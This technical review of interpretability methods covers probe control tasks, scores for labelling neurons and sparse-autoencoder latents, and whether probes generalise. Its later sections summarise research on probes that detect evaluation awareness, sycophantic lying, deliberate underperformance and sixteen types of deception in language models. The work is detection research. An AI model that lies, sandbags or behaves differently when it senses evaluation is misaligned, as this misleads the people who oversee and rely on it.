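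A single neuron can also respond to several kinds of things. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron faceted, as opposed to polysemantic, if those things share a meaning, as knives, forks and spoons do. They admit that nobody has an objective test for shared meaning. A neuron that fired on dogs, cats and fish would probably count as faceted, but the researcher would still be deciding that "animal" is what they share.

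### Why control tasks don't settle the level

Another possible safeguard is a control task, the random-label baseline that Barez and colleagues recommend. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this for tasks such as labelling words as nouns or verbs. They gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising which one went with each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random tags.

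Probes with nearly equal accuracy differed sharply in selectivity. A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an older language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising.

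Two papers object to the control-task method itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always keeps one tag in the control task, so the control is unnaturally easy and rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached about 74 per cent on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information useful for learning random labels.

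Even a perfect control task would not separate "dog" from "animal", because it compares a real label with a meaningless one, and "dog" and "animal" are both meaningful. With only the 700 texts, the two labels are identical on every example, so their selectivity must be identical. With all thousand texts, a probe on a rich layer could be highly selective for both. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong when a broader or narrower label fits the same data, because high selectivity only makes memorisation unlikely.

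However, researchers can build a control for a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning the state occurs, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, so they detect something more than position.

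An equivalent control for the thousand texts would shuffle the "dog" labels among the 400 animal texts. A probe that could read only A would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, because A responds the same way to every animal. The real labels would give much better results if the probe could read D. This control would reveal information more specific than "animal", but only in a dataset that already contained other animals.

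### What remains once one label is known

Conditional probing makes a related comparison without random labels. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, wanted to measure what a model's activations *R* reveal about a property beyond what some baseline *B* already reveals. They train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and activations together, and then subtract:

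Perf([*B*; *R*]) − Perf(*B*)

Hewitt explains the advantage in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* with an imaginary representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way. On a sample sentence, a baseline that sees only the words gets 75 per cent right and the representation gets 25 per cent, so the representation seems 50 points worse when the two are compared separately. Together they get everything right, which means the representation adds 25 points to what the words alone provide. In RoBERTa, a real language model, Hewitt and colleagues found that information about parts of speech beyond what the word itself provides lasted into deeper layers than a simple comparison had suggested.

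It might seem natural to apply this to levels by asking what the activations reveal about "animal" once the kind is known. The answer is always nothing. If *B* states whether a text is about a dog, a cat, a bird, a fish or no animal, it already settles whether the text is about an animal. In terms of entropy,

H(animal | kind) = 0,

so no activations could reduce the uncertainty further. A score of zero would tell us about the meanings of the labels and nothing about the model.

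The reverse question is informative because knowing whether a text is about an animal still leaves, on average, 0.32 bits of uncertainty about whether it is about a dog. D removes all of this uncertainty and A removes none. A positive result for a unit is therefore evidence against the claim that it represents only "animal". The same result shows less about a whole layer, because a layer that distinguishes dogs from cats may still contain a separate unit for animals.

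The first question fails only if the baseline specifies the kind completely. If *B* records only whether something is a dog, 0.83 bits of uncertainty about "animal" remain, and knowing *A* removes them all. A researcher can therefore ask whether a suspected animal unit adds information to a dog unit, but not whether it adds information to a full list of kinds.

### When the wording of the prompts sets the direction

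In many studies, researchers find a direction by writing two sets of prompts, averaging the model's activations for each, and subtracting one average from the other. They don't train a classifier on labelled examples from the test set, and they word the comparison examples themselves. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how much the wording matters for evaluation awareness.

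Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs without changing the text of the tasks. Across ten models, two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means they point the same way. Directions built from different pairs of wordings had an average similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

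The wording could even reverse a conclusion about model size. For four models from one family, Noël correlated size with how well the direction separated test prompts from users' requests. With the evaluation wording unchanged, the correlation was +0.94 for one wording of ordinary use and −0.82 for another. Across the 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fell within this range. In Noël's main analysis, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score.

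The test examples were another problem, because a classifier that only counted words, with no access to any model's activations, separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also randomly reversed the differences between paired prompts to build directions that carried no information about evaluation. These directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the scores published for four models.

The experiments show that one pair of wordings isn't enough to support comparisons between models. They don't show that models fail to represent evaluation, and Noël doesn't claim that they do. The main estimates come from only four models in one family. In two other families, the correlations were again sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but the sizes of the effects differed.

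The wordings also bear on how broad the label should be. Each wording presents a particular kind of evaluation, just as each text in the animal example presents a particular kind of animal. Noël found that 27 per cent of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, while 40 per cent was specific to the evaluation wording and 32 per cent to the wording of ordinary use. The common part is a better candidate for "evaluation" in general, though it could also reflect something else that all the prompts share. "Evaluation awareness" may be too broad a label for a direction from one wording, as "animal unit" is for D.

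Careful matching does not remove this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic, and argued that it was therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. But Noël's pairs shared identical task text and still gave very different directions. Using several wordings helps more than adding tasks. Current studies typically use one pair of wordings, but Noël estimates that a reliable ranking of models would need about nine, on a generous assumption about how much the models really differ.

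## Which scores notice a label that is too broad or too narrow?

Even with a good dataset, some popular scores give nearly the same result for the right label and for one that is far too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores for judging how well a label fits a unit, including probes, neurons and latents.

### Six pictures and a pet neuron

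Their opening example is an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. A researcher who doesn't know what the neuron responds to might consider the labels "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal".

Take "animal" first. All three firings are on animals, so precision is 3/3, or 1. The label covers all six pictures and the neuron fires on three of them, so recall is 3/6, or 0.5. For "dog", two of the three firings fall under the label, so precision is 2/3, and the neuron fires on both dog pictures, so recall is 1. A third score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of inputs where the unit fires and the label applies by the number where at least one of these holds:

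IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the right label is "pet", the broader label "animal" scores just as well on precision, and the narrower labels "dog" and "cat" score just as well on recall. IoU is the only one of the three scores that is highest for "pet" alone.

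Oikarinen and colleagues use the names of the first two columns the other way round. They treat the neuron's firing as the ground truth and the label as a prediction of it, so their "recall" is the share of firings that fall under the label, which for a probe is usually called precision. They call this choice arbitrary and note that it has led to conflicting definitions in the literature. Their results below use this report's names.

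### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests from this example. Both start with a unit and its correct label. The researcher then spoils the label on purpose and checks whether the score drops.

In the missing-labels test, the spoiled label is too narrow. Each input that has the label keeps it with probability 0.5 and otherwise loses it. In the extra-labels test, the spoiled label is too broad. If *m* of the *n* inputs have the label, they all keep it, and each of the others gains it with probability

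*m* / (*n* − *m*),

which on average doubles the number of labelled inputs. For "dog" in the thousand texts, *m* is 100, so each of the other 900 texts would have a one-in-nine chance of counting as a dog text.

Write *a*_k for the activations of unit *k*, *c* for the correct labels and *c*′ for the spoiled ones. The average change in a score *s* is

Δ*s*(*k*) = E[*s*(*a*_k, *c*′) − *s*(*a*_k, *c*)].

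The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted a spoiled label as detected if Δ*s*(*k*) was below −0.001, no matter how far below. To pass, a score had to detect the spoiled label for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, with real units and with simulated ones.

The real units came from eight settings, including output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, linear probes for bird attributes, and output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. Each simulated neuron matched a label exactly, and the labels applied to anything from about half the inputs to one in 10,000. The averages for the real units were as follows.

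| Score | Noticed labels that were too narrow (%) | Noticed labels that were too broad (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| AUPRC, firing as the truth | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| AUROC, label as the truth | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| AUROC, firing as the truth | 95.0 | 59.2 |
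| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |

Only the first five of the 18 scores passed. Eleven failed, and the results for the other two were inconclusive. Correlation is the Pearson coefficient between a unit's activations and the labels, and AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as a threshold moves. Recall's 45.7 per cent is roughly what chance would produce, because removing labels at random leaves recall unchanged on average and so lowers it for about half the units.

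The averages cover eight settings, and the results varied somewhat between them. In the output layer of a scene-classification network, F1 and IoU detected the missing labels for only 57 per cent of neurons, whereas correlation stayed above 97 per cent in every setting. The researchers had no independent way of knowing the correct label for the hidden neurons, so they chose the one with the highest IoU. The near-perfect results of IoU and F1 on those neurons are therefore weak evidence in their favour.

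### The usual AUROC misses labels that are too narrow

Two of the 18 scores are versions of AUROC, and a reader who works with probes could easily pick the wrong one. The paper's "AUC" treats the unit's firing as the truth and measures how well the label ranks the inputs. Probing studies normally treat the label as the truth, a version the appendix calls "Inverse AUC". Inverse AUC detected practically every label that was too broad but missed nearly half of those that were too narrow. A high AUROC in a probing study is therefore poor evidence that a "dog" probe has found "dog" rather than "animal".

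AUPRC's result also depends on whether it treats the unit's firing or the label as the truth. The version that passed uses the firing. A probing study would use the label, and that version is one of the two inconclusive scores. It did well on the real units and failed only in the simulation where the label applied to about half the inputs.

Most of the failures happen because the labels are rare. As an example, we can add 99,000 texts that involve no animal to the original thousand. Neither the dog unit D nor the animal unit A activates on any of the new texts. We then give each unit the other's label.

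| Score, on 100,000 texts | D labelled "animal" (too broad) | A labelled "dog" (too narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| AUROC, label as the truth | 0.625 | 0.998 |
| F1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is nearly perfect for both wrong labels because each produces only 300 errors in 100,000 texts. For A and "dog", AUROC compares each dog text with each of the 99,900 others. A ranks the dog text higher unless the other text is one of the 300 about a cat, a bird or a fish. Those comparisons are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is 1 − ½ × 300/99,900, or 0.998. On the original thousand texts, the same mistake gave 1 − ½ × 300/900, or 0.833, which might have made the researcher suspicious. Adding the new texts does not change F1 or IoU, because neither formula counts inputs that lack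 the label and do not activate the unit.

Balancing the test set with randomly drawn negatives would not fix AUROC, because near negatives would remain as rare as they were for the neuron that seemed to detect paper titles. AUROC is a better guide when near negatives make up a larger share of the negatives, which fits Balani and Panda's results. The experiments on real units show the same pattern. In the bird pictures, every attribute applied to at least 5 per cent of the images, and the usual AUROC detected the missing labels for every unit, including the linear probes. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in which a single class covers about 0.1 per cent of the images. In an image classifier trained on it, AUROC detected the missing labels for only 21 per cent of the output neurons.

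### Real superclasses

Adding labels at random is an unrealistic way to model a broader class, because when "dog" widens to "animal", the new members resemble the old ones, and a unit may respond to them weakly. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on the ImageNet classifier with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. For each of 1,000 single-class neurons, they replaced the correct class with its smallest superclass. For 400 units they had built to represent superclasses, they replaced the correct label with its largest subclass.

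The same scores passed with real superclasses and subclasses. Precision detected none of the superclasses, while F1 detected 99.8 per cent of them and correlation 99.6 per cent. Recall detected 44 per cent of the subclasses, the usual AUROC 54 per cent, F1 92 per cent and correlation all of them. A few failing scores improved with real superclasses. Accuracy, for example, rose from 46 to 71 per cent but was still well below the pass mark.

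These tests check only whether a score moves in the right direction. The researchers also paired every unit with every candidate label and measured how consistently each score put the correct pairs first, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, recall 0.80, and precision 0.67. Recall had failed the missing-labels test, but it probably did well here because most of the candidate labels were separate classes rather than a class and its subclass, so a preference for narrow labels did little harm. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on this ranking because most of the units were output neurons, which may differ from the hidden units that people usually want to explain.

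Cosine similarity also changes when a constant is added to every activation, even though this makes no functional difference because the next layer can offset it. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons, cosine similarity's result in this ranking experiment fell below 0.05, while the other scores did not change. They recommend correlation instead, which is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean.

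### Automatic descriptions of latents

The choice of score matters most for sparse autoencoders, which can produce hundreds of thousands of latents per layer. That is too many to describe by hand, so researchers use a language model. EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes a method in which the prompt contains texts on which the latent is active, the strength of activation on each token, and a list of the tokens that the latent makes the model being studied more likely to produce next. The language model then writes an explanation. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how EleutherAI's software Delphi scores the result. Delphi gives the explanation to a language model, which predicts which sentences activate the latent ("detection") and which tokens do ("fuzzing").

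The post also reports that 38 per cent of 50 such explanations failed a check by hand. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others were factually wrong or unreadable. The sample is small and comes from one autoencoder, but overly broad descriptions are a common complaint. *A Weight-Based OOC Explanation of SAE Features* (2026) observes that automatic descriptions are often high-level summaries of the texts that activate a latent.

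The easiest way to check a description favours broad ones. An evaluator can take the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, ask people whether the description fits each one, and report the share that it fits. This share is the description's precision, and making the description broader can never lower it. The method is popular partly because it takes little work. Raters need to look only at inputs that activate the unit, whereas measuring recall also requires finding inputs that fit the description but don't activate the unit. Of the 100,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 that don't activate D would contain only about three about other animals.

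Adding some random inputs is a common compromise. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the most active 0.2 per cent and 25 drawn at random. With this sampling, correlation detected 60.3 per cent of the labels that were too broad, down from 99.9 per cent. The 25 random texts have only about a 7 per cent chance of including any cat, bird or fish from the 100,000, so "animal" would usually predict D's behaviour in the sample perfectly. Researchers can oversample active inputs without this bias if they weight the results to undo the oversampling, but the estimate will be noisy because the sample will contain few near negatives.

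Precision on the most active examples can also miss a description that is too narrow. If a unit responded to animals in general but most strongly to dogs, its top 25 texts might all be about dogs, and "dog" would score perfectly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for writing explanations that hold over a wider range of activating texts.

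Other evaluators ask a language model or an image generator for new examples that fit the description, then check whether the unit fires on them more than on ordinary inputs. This favours narrow descriptions. A generator with the prompt "dog" would produce texts about dogs, and A would fire on all of them. A also fires on the cat texts among the ordinary inputs, which could reveal that "dog" is too narrow. But the evaluator counts every ordinary input as a negative, including any texts about dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these labels are already incomplete, as in the missing-labels test. Evaluators therefore tend to choose scores that missing labels barely affect, such as the usual AUROC, and those scores also fail to detect descriptions that are too narrow.

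The two methods have opposite biases, so combining them helps. Huang and colleagues (2023) estimated recall from generated examples and precision from existing text that a model had labelled, then computed F1. Some of the neuron descriptions they examined had very high correlations under the sampling that favours active inputs, but fairly low F1 scores.

### Trying to falsify a description

An evaluator won't notice that a description is too broad without testing it on inputs where it should fail. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find such inputs by collecting sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate a latent but do not activate it themselves. They use these sentences as negatives. For D, the negatives would include sentences about cats that read much like the dog sentences, which would count against the description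 "animal". These negatives serve the same purpose as near negatives in a probe's dataset, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess the rival label beforehand.

Ma and colleagues report that this way of choosing negatives exposes biases in existing methods. They also changed how descriptions are written. Their explainer breaks a description into components, so that it can cover a latent with several unrelated meanings, and refines it repeatedly by searching a tree of alternatives. They report that both changes improve the explanations. Breaking a description into components could also help when a class is only a union of kinds, because "dogs; cats" is a more cautious description than "pets".

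*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) extends the approach to latents labelled "reasoning". A language model examines passages that activate a latent and proposes what the latent detects. It then tries to refute the label by paraphrasing the passages that activate the latent most strongly, changing the vocabulary, syntax or style but keeping the meaning and the intent to reason. If the latent does not activate on a paraphrase, "reasoning" was too broad. The paper concludes that, in the settings it covers, the autoencoders can favour simple patterns that accompany reasoning over reasoning itself. Such a pattern might also occur in text that contains no reasoning, so a latent for it is not a narrower version of a reasoning latent in the way that D is a narrower version of A.

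### How reliably a latent fires on its own subject

When a latent does not fire on an input that its description covers, either the description is too broad or the latent is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to measure unreliability alone by leaving the description out. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and asked a language model to write ten more with the same shared traits and the same amount of variety. A latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires. This is in effect recall for an unstated label no broader than the examples. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

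They applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. An evaluator who looked only at activating examples would have missed their low sensitivity, because those examples looked coherent.

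The generated passages that failed to activate a latent might have been bad imitations of its real examples, so human raters compared passages with those examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79 per cent of the 62 failed passages to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that had activated the latent. The method may still have caused some failures. For three of the eight latents with high interpretability and zero sensitivity, the generated passages may have failed because nothing came before the target words.

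Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. The decline also appeared in seven types of autoencoder and remained after Tian and colleagues allowed for how often each latent fires. One known cause is absorption, in which a latent for a broader class stops firing on narrower categories that have their own latents. The averages cover only latents that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still responded to shortened passages. These filters excluded 79 per cent of the latents sampled from the largest autoencoders, so the averages may not hold for rarer or more complicated latents.

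Low sensitivity means that a feature claim based on the label is too broad, even if the label closely fits the latent's own examples. If a latent fires on half the passages about harmful requests, a researcher can use it to study those passages, but not how the model handles harmful requests in general. A label can also be too narrow despite high sensitivity. If all 15 examples for A happened to be about dogs, the language model would write ten more passages about dogs and A would fire on all of them, even though the label "dog" is too narrow.

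### Fit to the labels and use by the model

*FADE* (2025) evaluates a description with four scores, called clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, because each score can miss something. Together they cover the quality of the description, the unit's response to examples of the concept, and the unit's causal effect on the model's output. The paper finds that methods built around a single score often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. It also finds that descriptions improve when a more capable language model writes them and when the prompt includes more examples.

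No score can make up for examples missing from the test set. On the 700 texts without cats, birds or fish, even IoU and correlation would be perfect for both "dog" and "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes may still be unreliable in some settings. A good score may not even show that training produced anything meaningful, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with fully trained autoencoders on four standard measures.

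Of these scores, only the causal part of *FADE* tests Harding's requirement that the model use the information. The others describe only how inputs affect a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues say that leaving out the unit's effect on the output may be the main limitation of their framework. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports a small test of such effects, in which altering the activity of latents that had seemed related to reasoning hardly changed the model's benchmark results.

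## Does a probe trained on some kinds work on the others?

A probe can score well on a well-chosen dataset either by finding one signal for a class or by adding up separate signals for its kinds, so a good score can't show which it has done. The held-out-kind test is better at separating these possibilities. The researcher trains the probe on some kinds and tests it on kinds left out of training. If a probe for "animal" is trained on just dogs, cats and birds, it can recognise fish only by something they share with those animals.

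Both the training set and the test set need near negatives, and those in the test set should also resemble the new kind. If the new kind is fish, the test negatives might include texts about boats and seaweed.

### Three kinds in training and a fourth in the test

The earlier model has one unit each for dogs, cats, birds and fish, and no unit for animals in general. Each unit gives 1 for a text on its topic and 0 otherwise. A probe trained on the first three kinds puts weight on their units. The fish unit stays at 0 throughout training, so it gets no weight, and the probe misses every fish text.

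Now add the animal unit A, which gives 1 for any animal. The probe could use A, the three narrow units, or a mixture. Suppose training chooses the smallest weights that give every animal text a score of at least +1 and every other text a score of at most −1, as a common type of linear classifier does. The constant is then −1, and the weight on A plus the weight on each narrow unit must come to 2. Minimising

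*w*_A² + 3(2 − *w*_A)²

gives *w*_A = 1.5. A fish text scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe recognises it. If the probe had trained only on dogs, *w*_A would be 1 and a fish text would score exactly 0, on the borderline. Training on more kinds moves weight towards what they share.

But the probe can fail even though A exists. If A fires only half as strongly as the narrow units, a probe trained on three kinds gives a fish text a score of −0.14 and wrongly classifies it as negative. A probe that read only A would have found every fish text. In this example only the threshold is wrong, because fish texts still score higher than texts about no animal, and AUROC would be 1. With noisier units, the ranking can get worse too. A failed test therefore shows that this probe relied on something specific to its training kinds, but it doesn't show whether another probe could have found a general signal.

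Success on the other kinds is also limited evidence that a probe detects the broader class, because the kinds may have something else in common. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography and tested it on lies about science and history. AUROC was 1.0 for every pair of subjects. The paper warns that all the lies used the same template, so the probe may have learned the template.

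Transfer can also be partial. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon generally worked on others, but they were more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on, by an average of 14.0 per cent at the critical region of the sentence and 6.6 per cent at its final region. This suggests that the probes used both a shared signal and signals specific to each phenomenon.

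### Five types of truth and two unusual types of lie

Researchers have argued more about whether probes generalize for truth than for any other property. Some early studies found that a probe trained on true and false statements worked on new topics and even on strategic deception. Others found that such probes failed on negated statements, or that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to explain both sets of results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

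The researchers assembled true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The first four types have about 1,200 statements each, which a language model generated and the researchers filtered by hand. The false versions include plain negations, changed quantities and substituted facts, so they closely resemble the true ones. The ethical examples come from an existing dataset of short descriptions of actions.

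The researchers also built two datasets of lies. For the first, on sycophantic lying, they asked a model a science question, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A response counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer for the user's. Each lie is paired with an honest response to the same question and biography, except that the user favours the model's original answer. In the second dataset, called expectation-inverted, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie. The researchers added three existing benchmarks covering insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

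In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on the domain they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. They transferred to some of the existing benchmarks, but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance.

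The labelling partly explains that last result. If a true statement counts as a lie, a probe for literal truth should get the answers backwards. The failure on sycophantic lies is more informative because the labels there aren't reversed.

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes had failed to find it. But the joint probe can't be detecting literal truth alone, because it also does well on the expectation-inverted examples. Its output must depend partly on what the prompt asks for.

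### When are two probes similar?

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 0 for directions at right angles. Ying and colleagues found that this measure predicted transfer poorly. A probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth, yet the cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was near zero. A model's activations vary mainly along a few directions, fewer than 100 out of 8,192 in this case, so two probes can have very different weights on the remaining directions and still give the same answers.

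They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Take *a* = (1, 5) and *b* = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −24/26, or −0.92, so they seem almost opposed. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them, the new measure gives 99.75/100.25, or 0.995. The second axis barely affects either probe's output.

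Across pairs of domains, this measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. This is less surprising given that the measure is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test inputs. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also do well. The result is still a reason not to infer separate features from a low ordinary cosine similarity.

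Training a model further can also change how similar two kinds are. Probes trained on the truth types other than ethical scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, and 0.62 in the chat version, which has had additional training to make it a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two models from another family, the shift appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

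### Finding general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for both sorts of direction by adapting iterative nullspace projection, the method that Harding criticised. They first trained probes on all domains together and removed five directions in turn. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later ones also worked across domains. They then removed directions that only some domains shared, and trained probes on one domain at a time using what was left. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

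The procedure shows that the activations contain directions with both patterns, but a model with no general feature could produce much the same result. For example, a model might have the same four units for dogs, cats, birds and fish, but not A. A joint probe with equal weights on all four, (1, 1, 1, 1), recognises every animal. If we remove that direction, a new probe with weights of (3, −1, −1, −1) can still separate dogs from texts about no animal, but it gives cats a lower score than those texts. The procedure would then have found a "general" direction and a dog-specific one in a model that represents only the kinds.

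The five general directions rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the model has one unit per kind. In that case, no second direction at right angles to the first could detect all four animals, because its weights would have to add up to zero. A model with several separate signals for each domain could still produce five such directions.

To test the directions between these extremes, Ying and colleagues erased the linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types still worked on their own domains. If all the types depended on one shared direction, erasing it should have harmed all of them. Each retrained probe transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on which type had been erased. In a simplified model of these results, most of the shared information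 lay in directions common to three to six domains.

Finally, the researchers added some of these directions to the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which means the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's rose by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, a fall of about 7 per cent in the ratio.

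Ying and colleagues conclude that domain-specific directions steer better than general ones. But the effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions, which favours directions fitted to factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. The results are consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require testing questions from the other domains.

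### Facts, negated facts and counting

Whether a probe transfers can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

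From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new simple statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. A probe would do this if it detected only whether the city and country belong together. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both kinds of statement.

To explain this change, the researchers measured two directions from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues. The general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The reversing direction also separates them, but it points the opposite way for negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and by layer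 16 the general direction accounted for more.

Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12 and proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues argue that Bürger's group had observed one stage in the model's processing. Testing a probe on a kind left out of its training would have counted against a general truth feature at layer 7 but supported one several layers later.

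At layer 25, one of the later layers, probes trained on simple facts still worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but they did badly on statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the truth of the longer statements, but the first probe did not detect it. Scores began to drop with lists of three, where checking whether both cities match is no longer enough.

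Probes trained on single arithmetic operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on the three types of factual statement without counting, but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. Part of this failure is weak evidence about generality, because even probes trained on the hardest sums performed poorly on them. When no linear probe works well on the held-out kind, a failure to transfer can't show that the model represents that kind separately.

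The researchers also tried asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement. The directions they found for simple facts were then almost perpendicular, by ordinary cosine similarity, to those found without the question. Probes trained without the question were also less accurate in some layers when tested with it. The longer tasks differed from the simple ones in both length and difficulty, so Poulis and colleagues can't attribute every failure to the number of reasoning steps.

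### Sixteen types of deception

A probe for deception also has to cover behaviours as different as telling an outright lie, leaving something out and, for a model, pretending to be less capable than it is. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each of 16 types of deception from a published taxonomy, including white lies, evasion, concealment, bluffs and forgery.

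They used Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each type, they wrote an honest and a dishonest instruction and paired both with the same factual statements. The probe had to identify from the model's activations which instruction preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe was less able to rely on whether the statement was true. They also wrote seven pairs of control instructions for behaviour such as joking, role-play and admitting ignorance.

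For the main cross-test, they generated a dataset for each of the 16 types, worded differently from the training instructions, and ran every probe on every dataset. The matched probe ranked in the top three for its own type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected if the probes were ranked at random. It also beat a generic honest-or-dishonest probe in 12 cases.

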